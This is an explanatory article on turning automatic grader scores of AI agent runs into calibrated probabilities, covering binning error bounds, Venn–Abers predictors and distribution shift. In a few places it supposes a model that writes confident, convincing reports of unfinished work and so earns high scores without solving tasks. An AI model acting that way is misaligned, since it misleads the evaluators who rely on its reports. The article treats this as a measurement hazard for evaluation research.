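# When calibrated probabilities from AI evaluation scores stop being valid: new models, new tasks and new elicitation methods

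## Turning evaluation scores into probabilities

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and grades what the system does. Much of the grading is now automatic. The grader can be an ordinary program, such as a set of unit tests that runs on the code the system wrote, or a large language model (LLM) that rates the output against a rubric, a written set of scoring levels with criteria for each. Grading by a language model is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check such a judge for bias and calibration, and to compare its output with human judgements on a representative sample.

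The advice is needed because a score and a label are different things. A score is the continuous number an evaluation gives a case, such as a grader's rating, from 0 to 1, of one agent run. (An agent is an AI system that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a code executor, and decides for itself how to complete a task.) A label is the yes-or-no outcome that people want to know, established by a check they trust, such as an expert inspecting the run to see whether the task was solved. A case is positive if its label is yes, and the base rate is the fraction of positives in a population of cases.

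Scores are easier to obtain than labels that record whether a run solved its task, so evaluators would like to infer the labels from the scores. A score of 0.8 can be read as a probability only if about 80% of the runs with that score are solved. A grader may instead give a run 0.8 because it meets four of the five criteria in its rubric. Evaluators have to label some of the runs that scored 0.8 to find out how many are solved.

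The gap between passing a benchmark's tests and writing code that a project would accept can be large. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study by the evaluation group METR, in which four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches were for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that grades patches by running tests, and came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Pass rates from the automatic grader were on average about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' merge rates, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge. The maintainers' judgments were noisy too. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged, and METR scaled its figures to allow for that. The agents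 had one attempt each and no feedback, so the result is not an upper limit on what they can do. But passing the tests and being good enough to merge are different events, and the gap between them has to be measured.

### From a score to a probability

An evaluator can measure how often a label occurs at a given score by collecting cases that have both and counting them. These labelled cases form a calibration set, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes as instances that both humans and the judge have evaluated. The evaluator then uses these cases to fit a calibration map, a rule that turns a score into a probability.

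Suppose an automatic grader scores agent runs from 0 to 1, and the label is whether an expert finds the task truly solved. The evaluator pays experts to label 1,000 past runs, sorts the runs by score and divides them into five bins of 200. The experts find 140 runs solved in the highest-scoring bin, so its bin rate (the fraction of positives among cases whose scores fall in that bin) is 140/200 = 0.70. Any new run whose score falls in that bin gets a probability of 0.70. The other four bins work the same way with their own rates. The calibration map consists of the five score ranges and their bin rates.

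The evaluator also wrote down whether each task was short or long, and the top bin turns out to be a mixture:

| Runs in the top bin | Number | Positive | Fraction positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 150 | 120 | 0.80 |
| Long tasks | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| All | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |

The 0.70 is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of task, 0.80 and 0.40, weighted by each kind's share of the bin: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70.

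Is 0.70 then the wrong number? Not by the usual standard. Probabilities are calibrated if, among cases given probability *p*, a fraction *p* turn out positive. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on methods that attach guaranteed error margins to predictions, illustrate this with cases to which a model gives 20%: about 20% of them should be positive. In symbols, if $X$ is everything known about a case, $f(X)$ the probability it receives and $Y$ its label (1 for yes, 0 for no), the condition is

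$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X)) = f(X).$$

Calibration constrains only the average over all the cases that receive the same number. If the counts match the long-run rates, giving 0.70 to every run in the top bin is calibrated, and so is giving 0.80 to the short-task runs and 0.40 to the long-task ones. As the textbook points out, giving every case the base rate is also calibrated, but it doesn't help a user tell the cases apart.

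Miscalibration can also be worse at some predicted probabilities than at others, and an average will hide this. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, give the example of a predictor that assigns 0.2 to 90% of cases and 0.8 to the other 10%, when the true rates are 0.3 and 0.6. The average error is 0.11, but anyone who acts only on the high predictions relies on probabilities that are off by 0.20.

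Binning with equal numbers of cases per bin is an old method, which Gupta and Ramdas credit to a 2001 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan. Bins can instead have a fixed width (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on), but then some may end up nearly empty. Isotonic regression fits the best rule that never goes down as the score goes up, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose bins. A logistic curve has only two parameters and so, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, needs less labelled data, but it can end up less well calibrated when data is plentiful because it can take fewer shapes. None of these methods changes the grader, which is much of their appeal for LLM judges. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes the approach as learning a lightweight map from raw scores to human-aligned ones with a small labelled set, without retraining the judge.

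*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) applied such a map to real scores, though the target was an expert's rating rather than a yes-or-no label. A jury of three LLMs rated diagnoses more harshly than a panel of experts did. The researchers fitted an isotonic map for each juror and each type of score, using 300 expert scores of LLM diagnoses and 30 of the hospital ward's own diagnoses. The mapping removed the average gap between jury and experts, as the fitting method guarantees. It also shrank the spread between the best and worst models from 29% to 13%, because it raised every score towards a fixed maximum of 5. The raw scores had therefore overstated the differences between models, as measured on the experts' scale.

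### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A score can rank cases perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives an invented example in which an AI system drafts five summaries of legal cases. Someone who has worked as a paralegal scores them on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 is the lowest acceptable score, and gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. An LLM judge gives the same five drafts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two rankings are identical, but the paralegal accepts three drafts and the judge accepts none.

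*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives the starker example of a model that returns slightly under 0.5 for every negative and slightly over 0.5 for every positive. It separates the two groups perfectly, but the cases it scores at about 50% are all either certain or impossible. This model would have a perfect AUC, the most common measure of ranking, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that the AUC ignores miscalibration, since any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged. For instance, cubing every score turns a 0.8 into about 0.51 without changing the AUC.

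This happens with real judges too. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings from workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation. All 33 ordered pairs of responses better than chance, but the share of responses they scored 7 or above ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Two configurations had almost the same ordering accuracy (0.595 and 0.596) but average scores 4.4 points apart. Each response had only one human rating, so some of the disagreement on individual responses must be noise in the workers' ratings. But the mean score of every configuration differed consistently from the workers' mean, which noise that averages out to zero would not produce.

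Calibrating the scores against labels removed most of this error, provided that the calibration map predicted the right event. When Lyu and Thompson calibrated the scores to predict the probability of acceptance, the error in the overall acceptance share fell to at most 0.1 percentage points. When they instead predicted the average rating and counted how many predictions were 7 or more, the median error was still 10.7 points, because predictions of an average cluster together and too few reach 7. Calibration can correct a score's scale, but it can't add information about individual cases that the score lacks. The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, and a single constant fitted to the labels, without a judge, also got the overall share about right.

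*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) distinguishes choosing the better of two systems, which requires only that scores be in the right order, from reporting a level or checking it against a threshold, which requires that they be on the right scale. In its experiment on 4,961 chatbot prompts, which used GPT-5's labels in place of expensive ones, 95% confidence intervals built from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. Landesberg and Narayan add that raw scores can also rank two systems in the wrong order if the judge overrates one system's style, such as long or flattering answers.

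### From labelled runs to future runs

A count of past runs describes only those runs. To assign a probability of 0.70 to a run that no expert has seen, the evaluator needs an assumption that connects the new run to the old ones. The standard assumption is that the runs are exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, so the new run could have been any of the labelled ones.

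If an evaluator draws 1,001 agent runs at random from an archive and has experts label the first 1,000, the unlabelled run differs from the others only in its place in a random order. The runs are exchangeable but not independent, because drawing without replacement makes each draw depend slightly on the others. The finite-sample proofs for binning and for Venn predictors, a related family of methods, assume either exchangeability or the somewhat stronger condition that the cases are drawn independently from one distribution.

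Besides the model and the task, a run depends on elicitation, which is everything an evaluator does to bring out a model's ability in a test, including the scaffold, prompting, fine-tuning and computing budget. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control loop around the model, and the two together make up an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as mediating between the LLM and its environment and structuring its reasoning and planning. If any part of the elicitation changes, the new runs come from a different population than the archived ones, even if the model's name is the same.

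Statisticians classify such changes by what stays fixed. Here $x$ is what the evaluator records about a run (its score and task length), and $y$ is the run's label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) factors the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ and defines the standard types of change according to which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the chance of a positive for each kind of case stays the same, so $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ becomes $q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. For example, next quarter's task suite might have more long tasks, while experts would still find 80% of top-bin runs on short tasks solved and 40% of those on long tasks. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar two-group example to show why exchangeability fails. The calibration data has too many cases from one group, so the new case no longer behaves like a random draw from the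 pool.

Under label shift, the base rate changes but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, so $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ becomes $q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. For example, an evaluator might move from a suite where the agent solves most tasks to one where it solves few, while solved and failed runs each score as they did before. The chance of a positive at a given score does change in this case, because failures now make up a larger share of the runs with that score.

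Concept shift means that the chance of a positive changes for cases that look the same, so $p(y \mid x)$ becomes $q(y \mid x)$. For example, a newer model might write a tidy, confident closing summary whether or not it has solved the task, and its failures would then get high scores. A run with the same score on a task of the same length would be less likely to be a success than before. What counts as a positive can also drift. METR expects that maintainers' standards for merging code may change as agents write and review more of it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type, because the change can't be learned from the old data and no method is robust to arbitrary changes in how labels relate to features.

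Which type of shift a change counts as can depend on what records the evaluator kept. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that losing information about the cases can destroy the covariate shift property. In the example, an evaluator who had kept the scores but not the task lengths would see runs with the same score succeed at a different rate than before, and could not tell whether the mix of tasks or the meaning of a high score had changed.

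The 0.70 came from 150 runs on short tasks and 50 on long ones. The runs used a particular set of models and scaffolds, and experts judged them by the standard they held at the time. For which future runs does the 0.70 hold?

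## What is proved about binning and Venn predictors

Binning and Venn predictors turn scores into probabilities with proofs that hold for any finite number of labels and any relationship between scores and labels. Statisticians call such proofs distribution-free because they assume nothing about the distribution of cases beyond exchangeability or independence. Binning gives each case one probability with a margin of error, while a Venn predictor gives it two probabilities, one of which is exactly calibrated.

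### The error bound for binning

Gupta and Ramdas prove a bound for binning with equal numbers of cases per bin, which they call uniform-mass binning. With $n$ labelled cases and $B$ bins, the evaluator

1. sorts the cases by score;
2. takes $B-1$ evenly spaced cases from the sorted list and uses their scores as the boundaries between bins;
3. computes the fraction of positives among the cases strictly between each pair of boundaries; and
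4. gives each new case the rate of the bin that its score falls in.

Each bin also has a true rate, which is the fraction of positives among all the cases in the population whose scores fall between its boundaries. The theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the draw of the labelled cases, every bin rate is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1)}}$$

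of its true rate. The logarithm is natural, and $\lfloor n/B \rfloor$ is $n/B$ rounded down.

For the 1,000 labelled agent runs in five bins, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\log(100)/(2 \times 199)} \approx 0.108$. The top bin's observed rate is 0.70, so its true rate is between about 0.59 and 0.81. The evaluator in that example also counted the runs on the bin boundaries, as the original 2001 method does, which increases the margin by at most 1/200, to 0.113.

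Halving the margin takes about four times as many labels. Using ten bins instead of five would raise the margin to 0.16, because each bin would hold half as many runs. Lowering the failure probability to $\alpha = 0.01$ would raise it only to 0.13. Gupta and Ramdas suggest five bins for 1,000 labels, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, which give margins of at most 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. The margin does not depend on a bin's rate, though tighter bounds exist for bins with very few positives.

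The proof is difficult because the evaluator uses the same scores both to place the boundaries and to fill the bins. A boundary at the 800th score depends on all the other scores, so it isn't obvious that the runs above it are a fair sample of high-scoring runs. Gupta and Ramdas solve this with a property of order statistics (sorted samples). Given the boundaries, the scores between two neighbouring ones, ignoring their order, behave like independent draws from the part of the score distribution in that range. Their labels are then independent too, and each is positive with probability equal to the bin's true rate.

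By Hoeffding's inequality, the fraction of heads in $m$ independent tosses differs from the true chance by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\alpha/B$, with $m = \lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1$, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula. Each of the $B$ bins then fails with probability at most $\alpha/B$, so by the union bound the probability that any of them fails is at most $\alpha$.

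If all cases come independently from one distribution, the labels in a bin are independent draws with the same probability of being positive, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The bound covers a new case in that bin only because the assumption gives its label the same probability. If new runs come from a different population, the margin of 0.11 still holds for the old population but is not guaranteed for the new one, and the evaluator's calculation will not show that anything has changed.

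Independence can fail even when nothing has changed over time. Suppose the 1,000 runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and some tasks are much harder than others. Attempts at the same task then tend to get the same label, so the fraction of positives in a bin varies more than it would over 200 coin tosses. The theorem also assumes that no two scores are equal, which is false for a grader that gives whole-number ratings. Gupta and Ramdas break ties by adding a tiny random number to each score.

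### Marginal and conditional calibration

The bound covers all the bins at once. Gupta and Ramdas call this conditional calibration, because it holds whatever probability a case receives. Marginal calibration is weaker. If $h(X)$ is the probability that a case with features $X$ receives, it requires only that

$$P\big(\,|P(Y=1 \mid h(X)) - h(X)| \le \varepsilon\,\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where the outer probability covers both the draw of the labelled cases and the draw of the new one. A method can meet this requirement with $\alpha = 0.1$ even if a bin that holds a tenth of the cases always has a badly wrong rate.

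Because marginal calibration doesn't need the union bound, its margin has $\log(2/\alpha)$ in place of $\log(2B/\alpha)$, which gives 0.087 in the running example. The average error is smaller again. Gupta and Ramdas show that the gap between a case's probability and its bin's true rate, averaged over cases and over calibration sets, is at most $\sqrt{B/2n}$, or 0.05 here. (Both results are for a version of the method that adds a negligible amount of random noise, so that no two bins have the same rate.)

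Gupta and Ramdas tested the theory on a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, in which the label is whether the customer defaulted. They built a scoring model from half of the data and drew calibration and test sets from the other half 100 times, with ten bins and a target of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) had proved an earlier guarantee, in *Distribution-free binary classification*, for a version of binning that uses some labels to place the boundaries and the others to estimate the rates. That guarantee would require about 17,500 labels for marginal calibration even if a constant in its proof could be improved from 2,000 to 100, but 1,000 labels were enough in the experiment. For binning that uses the same labels for both steps, the new theory required 1,500 labels for marginal calibration and 2,900 for conditional calibration. In the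 experiment, 500 were enough for marginal calibration.

Some excess is unavoidable because a distribution-free bound has to hold for the worst possible distribution. With 3,000 and 7,000 labels, the bound for marginal calibration almost matched the observed result. Isotonic regression and fixed-width bins also did well on marginal calibration, but they failed on conditional calibration because some of their bins had few cases and large errors. The experiment is good evidence of how tight the bounds are, but it didn't test what happens when the population changes, because the test customers came from the same random shuffle as the labelled ones and so were exchangeable with them by construction.

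### Why smooth curves have no such guarantee

Binning loses information because a run that barely reaches the top bin gets the same probability as the highest-scoring run. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the scores, and temperature scaling fits a similar curve with a single parameter. Both avoid this loss by always giving different scores different probabilities. Gupta and colleagues proved that no method with this property can have a distribution-free guarantee whose margin shrinks to zero as the labels accumulate. Such a guarantee requires discrete outputs, like the five rates of five bins.

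Continuous scores almost never repeat, so the evaluator sees at most one label at each exact score. From one success, the evaluator can't tell whether every run at that score succeeds or only half do. If a curve's outputs were within $\varepsilon$ of the true rates with probability $1-\alpha$ for every distribution, an interval reaching $\varepsilon$ to either side of the output would cover the true rate with the same probability. Gupta and colleagues show that, when scores never repeat, such an interval must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, with that probability. Only wide intervals can do that when the labels are fair coin tosses, so $2\varepsilon$ must be at least $0.5 - \alpha$ for some distribution. With $\alpha = 0.1$, no number of labels can guarantee a margin below 0.2 for every distribution.

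Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example of how fragile calibration is when outputs are continuous. Let $X$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the label be positive exactly when $X$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. Predicting 1/2 for every case is perfectly calibrated. Suppose instead that the prediction rises very slightly as $X$ increases, from just under 1/2 to just over 1/2. Each prediction then belongs to a single value of $X$, for which the true probability is 0 or 1, so the average calibration error jumps from 0 to 1/2. An evaluator who sorted these predictions into two bins, above and below 1/2, would measure an error close to zero.

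Platt scaling can still be a reasonable method when labels are scarce. In the credit experiment with only 1,000 labels, one of the best methods averaged a fitted curve's outputs, rather than the labels, within each bin, so it benefited from the 15,000 other cases that went into the curve. But the evaluator gives up a guarantee that holds even if the curve has the wrong shape.

### Venn predictors

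Each bin's rate is exactly the share of positives among the labelled cases in that bin. In the top bin, for example, the rate is 70%, and exactly 70% of the 200 labelled runs are positive. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, call this property in-sample calibration and show that the only procedures that have it are those that sort cases into bins and average the labels in each. Isotonic regression is one such procedure, because it fits a step function in which the height of each step is the average label of the cases on it.

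The calibration error arises because the new case isn't in the sample. Venn predictors, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, put it there. Since the evaluator doesn't know the new case's label, they try both. Take a new run that scores in the top bin, and suppose that the evaluator fixed the bin boundaries in advance. Counting the run as a failure makes 140 positives out of 201, and counting it as a success makes 141:

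$$p_0 = \frac{140}{201} \approx 0.697, \qquad p_1 = \frac{141}{201} \approx 0.701.$$

The same recipe works with any rule for grouping the $n+1$ cases, as long as the grouping doesn't depend on their order.

Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, give the guarantee its simplest form. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the two probabilities and $Y$ the new case's true label. Then $P_Y$, which is $P_1$ if the case is positive and $P_0$ if it is negative, is perfectly calibrated:

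$$P(Y = 1 \mid P_Y) = P_Y.$$

The proof starts by pooling all $n+1$ cases with their true labels, ignoring which one is new. Since the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. $P_Y$ is the fraction of positives in the new case's group when that case has its true label. If $P_Y$ is 0.70, for example, the new case is equally likely to be any case in the groups where 70% of cases are positive, so it is positive with probability 0.70.

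Unlike the binning bound, this result is exact and has no failure probability $\alpha$. Vovk and Petej state it for independent cases, but the argument uses only exchangeability. However, the guarantee covers only the member of the pair that corresponds to the true label, and the evaluator can't tell which one that is without knowing the label.

### What the interval does not contain

The theorem doesn't imply that the pair, read as an interval, contains the case's true probability, and in general this is false, even when the data are independent and identically distributed. Some papers claim it nonetheless. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which describes a software library, states that a Venn prediction is "guaranteed to contain the conditional probability". *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) describes the interval from a Venn–Abers predictor, the most common kind,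 as "guaranteed to contain the true probability" when the data are independent and identically distributed.

The short and long tasks are a counterexample. Suppose the long-run success rate of top-bin runs is 80% on short tasks and 40% on long tasks. Then every new run in the bin has a true probability of success of either 0.80 or 0.40, given what the evaluator recorded about it, and the interval from 0.697 to 0.701 contains neither value.

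The interval usually misses even the true rate of the whole bin. If that rate is 0.70, the interval contains it only when exactly 140 of the 200 labelled runs are positive, which happens in about 6% of samples. The interval is 0.005 wide, but a rate estimated from 200 runs is typically off by about 0.03. More generally, Gupta and colleagues point out that the width of a Venn interval often shrinks as $1/n$, while the error in an estimated rate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

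$P_Y$ can be perfectly calibrated even though both members of the pair are usually wrong about the rate, because it depends on the new label as well as the old ones. Suppose that by luck 150 of the 201 runs are positive. The new run is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its chance of being positive, given that total, is 150/201, or about 0.746. $P_Y$ has the same value, so the calibration is exact. But the evaluator knows only the 200 labelled runs, and given those alone, the new run's chance of being positive is still 0.70.

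No method can keep its intervals short and still guarantee that they cover each case's true probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a method's intervals cover each case's true probability at least 90% of the time, for every distribution, then they also contain the label at least 90% of the time whenever the recorded features never repeat exactly. An interval can contain a yes-or-no label only if it reaches 0 or 1. Petej and Vovk (2026), in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, cite this result and make a weaker claim for their own method. Its interval contains a number that is calibrated relative to some body of information, which needn't include everything known about the case.

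Researchers still disagree somewhat about what a narrow interval guarantees. Petej and Vovk interpret the theorem to mean that an interval is approximately calibrated if it is narrow enough. Gupta and colleagues tried to prove that the interval's midpoint is calibrated to within half the interval's width. They couldn't, and they offer the case of a single bin as evidence that no such result is possible. The midpoint is always close to a calibrated number, but a prediction close to a calibrated one can still be badly calibrated, as the slightly tilted prediction of 1/2 was. An evaluator who wants to say how far the top bin's true rate might be from 0.70 should therefore quote the binning margin of 0.11, not the Venn width of 0.005.

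### Venn–Abers predictors

A Venn–Abers predictor uses isotonic regression to choose the groups. To get $p_0$, the evaluator adds the new case to the calibration set as a negative, fits isotonic regression to all the cases and takes the fitted value at the new case's score. Repeating this with the new case as a positive gives $p_1$.

The fit is easy to do by hand. Start by treating each case as its own step, with its label as the height. Wherever a step is higher than the next one to its right, merge the two and give the merged step the average label of its cases. Stop when the heights never fall. Here is the calculation for eight labelled runs and a new run that scores 0.5:

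| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | **0.5 (new)** | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, new run as a failure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | **1/3** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels, new run as a success | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | **2/3** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

If the new run is labelled a failure, it joins the success at 0.3 and the failure at 0.4, so one of the three runs in the group is a success. If it is labelled a success, it joins the success at 0.6 and the failure at 0.7, so two of the three are successes. The pair is therefore (1/3, 2/3). It is this wide because there are so few labels that adding one can change the groups.

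People who need a single number can merge the pair. Vovk and Petej derive the formula $p = p_1/(1 - p_0 + p_1)$, which gives 1/2 here. This value minimises the worst-case regret under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The theorem doesn't cover the merged number, and Vovk and Petej advise against dropping the pair, because the gap between its two probabilities helps show how uncertain the prediction is.

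Ordinary isotonic regression, fitted without the new case, often outputs a probability of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the scale. A single wrong prediction made with such a probability makes the log loss infinite, and isotonic regression had infinite log loss in all of Vovk and Petej's experiments, which used nine datasets and six kinds of classifier. The merged Venn–Abers probability is never 0 or 1, and the Venn–Abers method or a simplified version of it had the lowest log loss on eight of the nine datasets.

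A method with a guarantee isn't necessarily more accurate than one without. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's benchmark of 21 classifiers on tabular data, Venn–Abers predictors cut log loss by 14.2% on average and improved it in 63% of instances. Beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve and has no distribution-free guarantee, cut it by 13.7% on average and improved it in 67% of instances. Recalibrating the strongest classifiers often made no difference or did harm.

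The theorem also requires the scoring rule to treat the new case and the labelled ones alike. The simplified version breaks this condition because it trains the scoring rule and calibrates it on the same labelled cases. Vovk and Petej show how badly this can fail, using an artificial scoring rule that has memorised its training data. It gives every labelled case a 0 or a 1 and every unseen case a 2. Half of all cases are positive, but the interval for each new case runs from about 2/3 to 1. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) avoids the problem by fixing the scoring rule first and then calibrating it on separate data. An LLM grader with a fixed rubric meets this condition, unless someone adjusted its prompt or rubric to fit the runs in the calibration set.

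### Outcomes that are not yes or no

Experts may rate a run from 1 to 5 instead of passing or failing it. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2025) extends the method to such outcomes, and to targets other than the average, such as quantiles. The evaluator adds the new case with each possible outcome in turn, refits a binning method each time and collects the resulting predictions in a set. If the cases are exchangeable, the binning method is calibrated in-sample and a mild condition on the variance holds, the set contains a perfectly calibrated prediction, which is again the one that comes from the true outcome.

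Calibration here holds on average over all the calibration sets that the evaluator might have drawn. Van der Laan and Alaa call this marginal calibration, and they call calibration given the one calibration set in hand conditional. Gupta and Ramdas use the two words slightly differently. Van der Laan and Alaa prove conditional calibration only in the limit of many labels, and the result also requires independent cases and a number of bins that grows slowly enough.

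The exact guarantee is of little use without a sensible choice of bins, as the two extreme cases show. With one case per bin, the set of predictions contains every possible outcome. It therefore includes the true outcome, which is a perfectly calibrated prediction of itself, but the set is useless. With a single bin, every prediction in the set is close to the base rate, which is calibrated but uninformative. The same paper also gives a version that calibrates within subpopulations, which could be short and long tasks.

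When outcomes have no upper limit, such as the hours a task takes, adding the new case with an arbitrarily large outcome would make the interval infinite. Petej and Vovk therefore cap the new outcome at the smallest and largest outcomes in the calibration set. With 1,000 labelled cases, the capped outcome equals the real one at least 99.8% of the time, and the guarantee applies to the capped one. In their experiments, the gain in accuracy over standard methods was smaller than they had hoped and disappeared on smaller datasets.

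### Narrow intervals for unfamiliar cases

The width of a Venn–Abers interval measures how much one more label could change the fitted value. It therefore indicates how much labelled data there is near the new score in the ranking, not how similar the new case is to the labelled ones.

Suppose the 99 highest-scoring runs in a calibration set are all successes, with scores between 0.90 and 0.94, and the runs below them are a mix of successes and failures. A new model writes more polished reports than any model in the set, and one of its runs scores 0.99. If the evaluator counts this run as a failure, isotonic regression merges it with the 99 successes below it, so $p_0 = 99/100 = 0.99$. If the evaluator counts it as a success, $p_1 = 1$. The interval from 0.99 to 1 is narrow, even though no expert has labelled a run with such a high score or a run by this model.

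With only nine successes at the top, the interval would run from 0.90 to 1, so its width depends on the amount of data. It doesn't depend on how far the new score is from the old ones, because isotonic regression uses only their order, so a score of 0.941 would get the same interval as 0.99. The interval also doesn't depend on how the new model performs, because the evaluator computes both ends from the old labels and two hypothetical ones. It would still be 0.99 to 1 if all the new model's high-scoring runs failed. The binning margin has the same limitation, since it depends only on $n$, $B$ and $\alpha$.

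## How changes in tasks, models and elicitation break the proofs

Runs with a new task suite, model or scaffold come from a different population than the labelled runs, so the guarantees for binning and Venn predictors no longer apply to them.

The old labels don't become worthless when that happens. Let $\hat r$ be the top bin's observed rate, $r$ its true rate in the old population and $r'$ its true rate in the new one. The binning theorem still puts $\hat r$ within $\varepsilon$ of $r$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it does,

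$$|\hat r - r'| \le \varepsilon + |r' - r|.$$

Labelling more runs from the old population shrinks $\varepsilon$ but does not change $|r' - r|$, so an evaluator with a million such labels would know the old rate almost exactly but could still be badly wrong about the new one.

### Shares and rates

A bin's true rate is the sum, over kinds of task, of each kind's share of the bin times its positive rate within the bin. If kind $k$ has share $s_k$ and positive rate $r_k$, then

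$$r = \sum_k s_k r_k.$$

A new mix of tasks changes the shares. A new model or elicitation method can change the rates as well. Here are some cases for the top bin, treating the observed fractions as the true ones so as to leave sampling error aside:

| Runs in the top bin | Share of long tasks | Rate on short tasks | Rate on long tasks | Bin's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old population | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
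| More long tasks | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| New model solves more of its high-scoring runs | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| New model earns high scores without solving the tasks | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| More long tasks, and a model that solves more | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

If long tasks rise from a quarter of the bin to three quarters, the true rate falls to 0.50, well below the binning margin's range of 0.59 to 0.81. The rates for the two kinds of task differ by 0.40, so the long-task share can rise by about 0.27, to just over half the bin, before this shift alone moves the true rate outside that range.

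A model that writes convincing reports of unfinished work also lowers the rate to 0.50, with the task mix unchanged. If an evaluator labelled a fresh sample of top-bin runs and found half of them solved, they would have to break the sample down by task length to learn which change had caused the drop. In the last row, the bin rate has barely moved, so a spot check of the whole bin would probably miss the problem. But if the evaluator reports separate probabilities for short and long tasks, those probabilities would now be too low by 0.10 for short tasks and 0.20 for long ones.

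The shares in the identity are shares of the bin, which can differ a lot from shares of the task suite. Suppose half of the 1,000 labelled runs were on short tasks and half on long tasks. Then 30% of the short-task runs reached the top bin (150 of 500), but only 10% of the long-task runs did (50 of 500). At those rates, if a new suite had 75% long tasks, half the runs in the top bin would be on long tasks, and the bin's true rate would be 0.60. For long tasks to make up three-quarters of the bin, they would have to make up 90% of the suite.

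So a new model can change the shares of long and short tasks in a bin even if the suite stays the same. Suppose it reaches the top bin on 30% of long tasks instead of 10%, and that on each kind of task a high-scoring run is as likely to be a success as before. Long tasks now make up half the bin, and the bin's true success rate is 0.60. The probability attached to a high score has to fall because the model now gets more high scores on long tasks, which are harder.

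The total change splits into two terms:

$$r' - r = \underbrace{\sum_k (s'_k - s_k)\, r_k}_{\text{shares}} + \underbrace{\sum_k s'_k\,(r'_k - r_k)}_{\text{rates}}.$$

The evaluator can estimate the share term without new labels by counting the kinds of task among the new high-scoring runs and using the existing estimates of the old success rates, so weights can correct it. The share term is also limited in size, because an average of 0.80 and 0.40 must lie between them. The rate term depends on how often the new runs succeed, and nothing in the old data limits it.

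*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a comparable bound for conformal prediction, which outputs a set of outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the cases are independent and the labelled ones share a distribution, that probability drops by at most $2d - d^2$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of a labelled case and the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For top-bin runs described by length and label, the shift to more long tasks gives $d = 0.5$. The probability can then drop by up to 75 percentage points, which reduces a 90% guarantee to 15%.

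That is very pessimistic for a change that moved the bin rate by 0.20. Barber and colleagues show that the bound can be much tighter if $d$ compares only the prediction errors rather than whole cases. Both forms of $d$ depend on the new labels, so an evaluator without them has to assume $d$ is small.

### When elicitation changes the label

So far, the label has meant that an expert found the task solved in one particular run. If the scaffold changes, the labels on old runs stay correct, but the new runs have their own shares and rates, which may be higher or lower.

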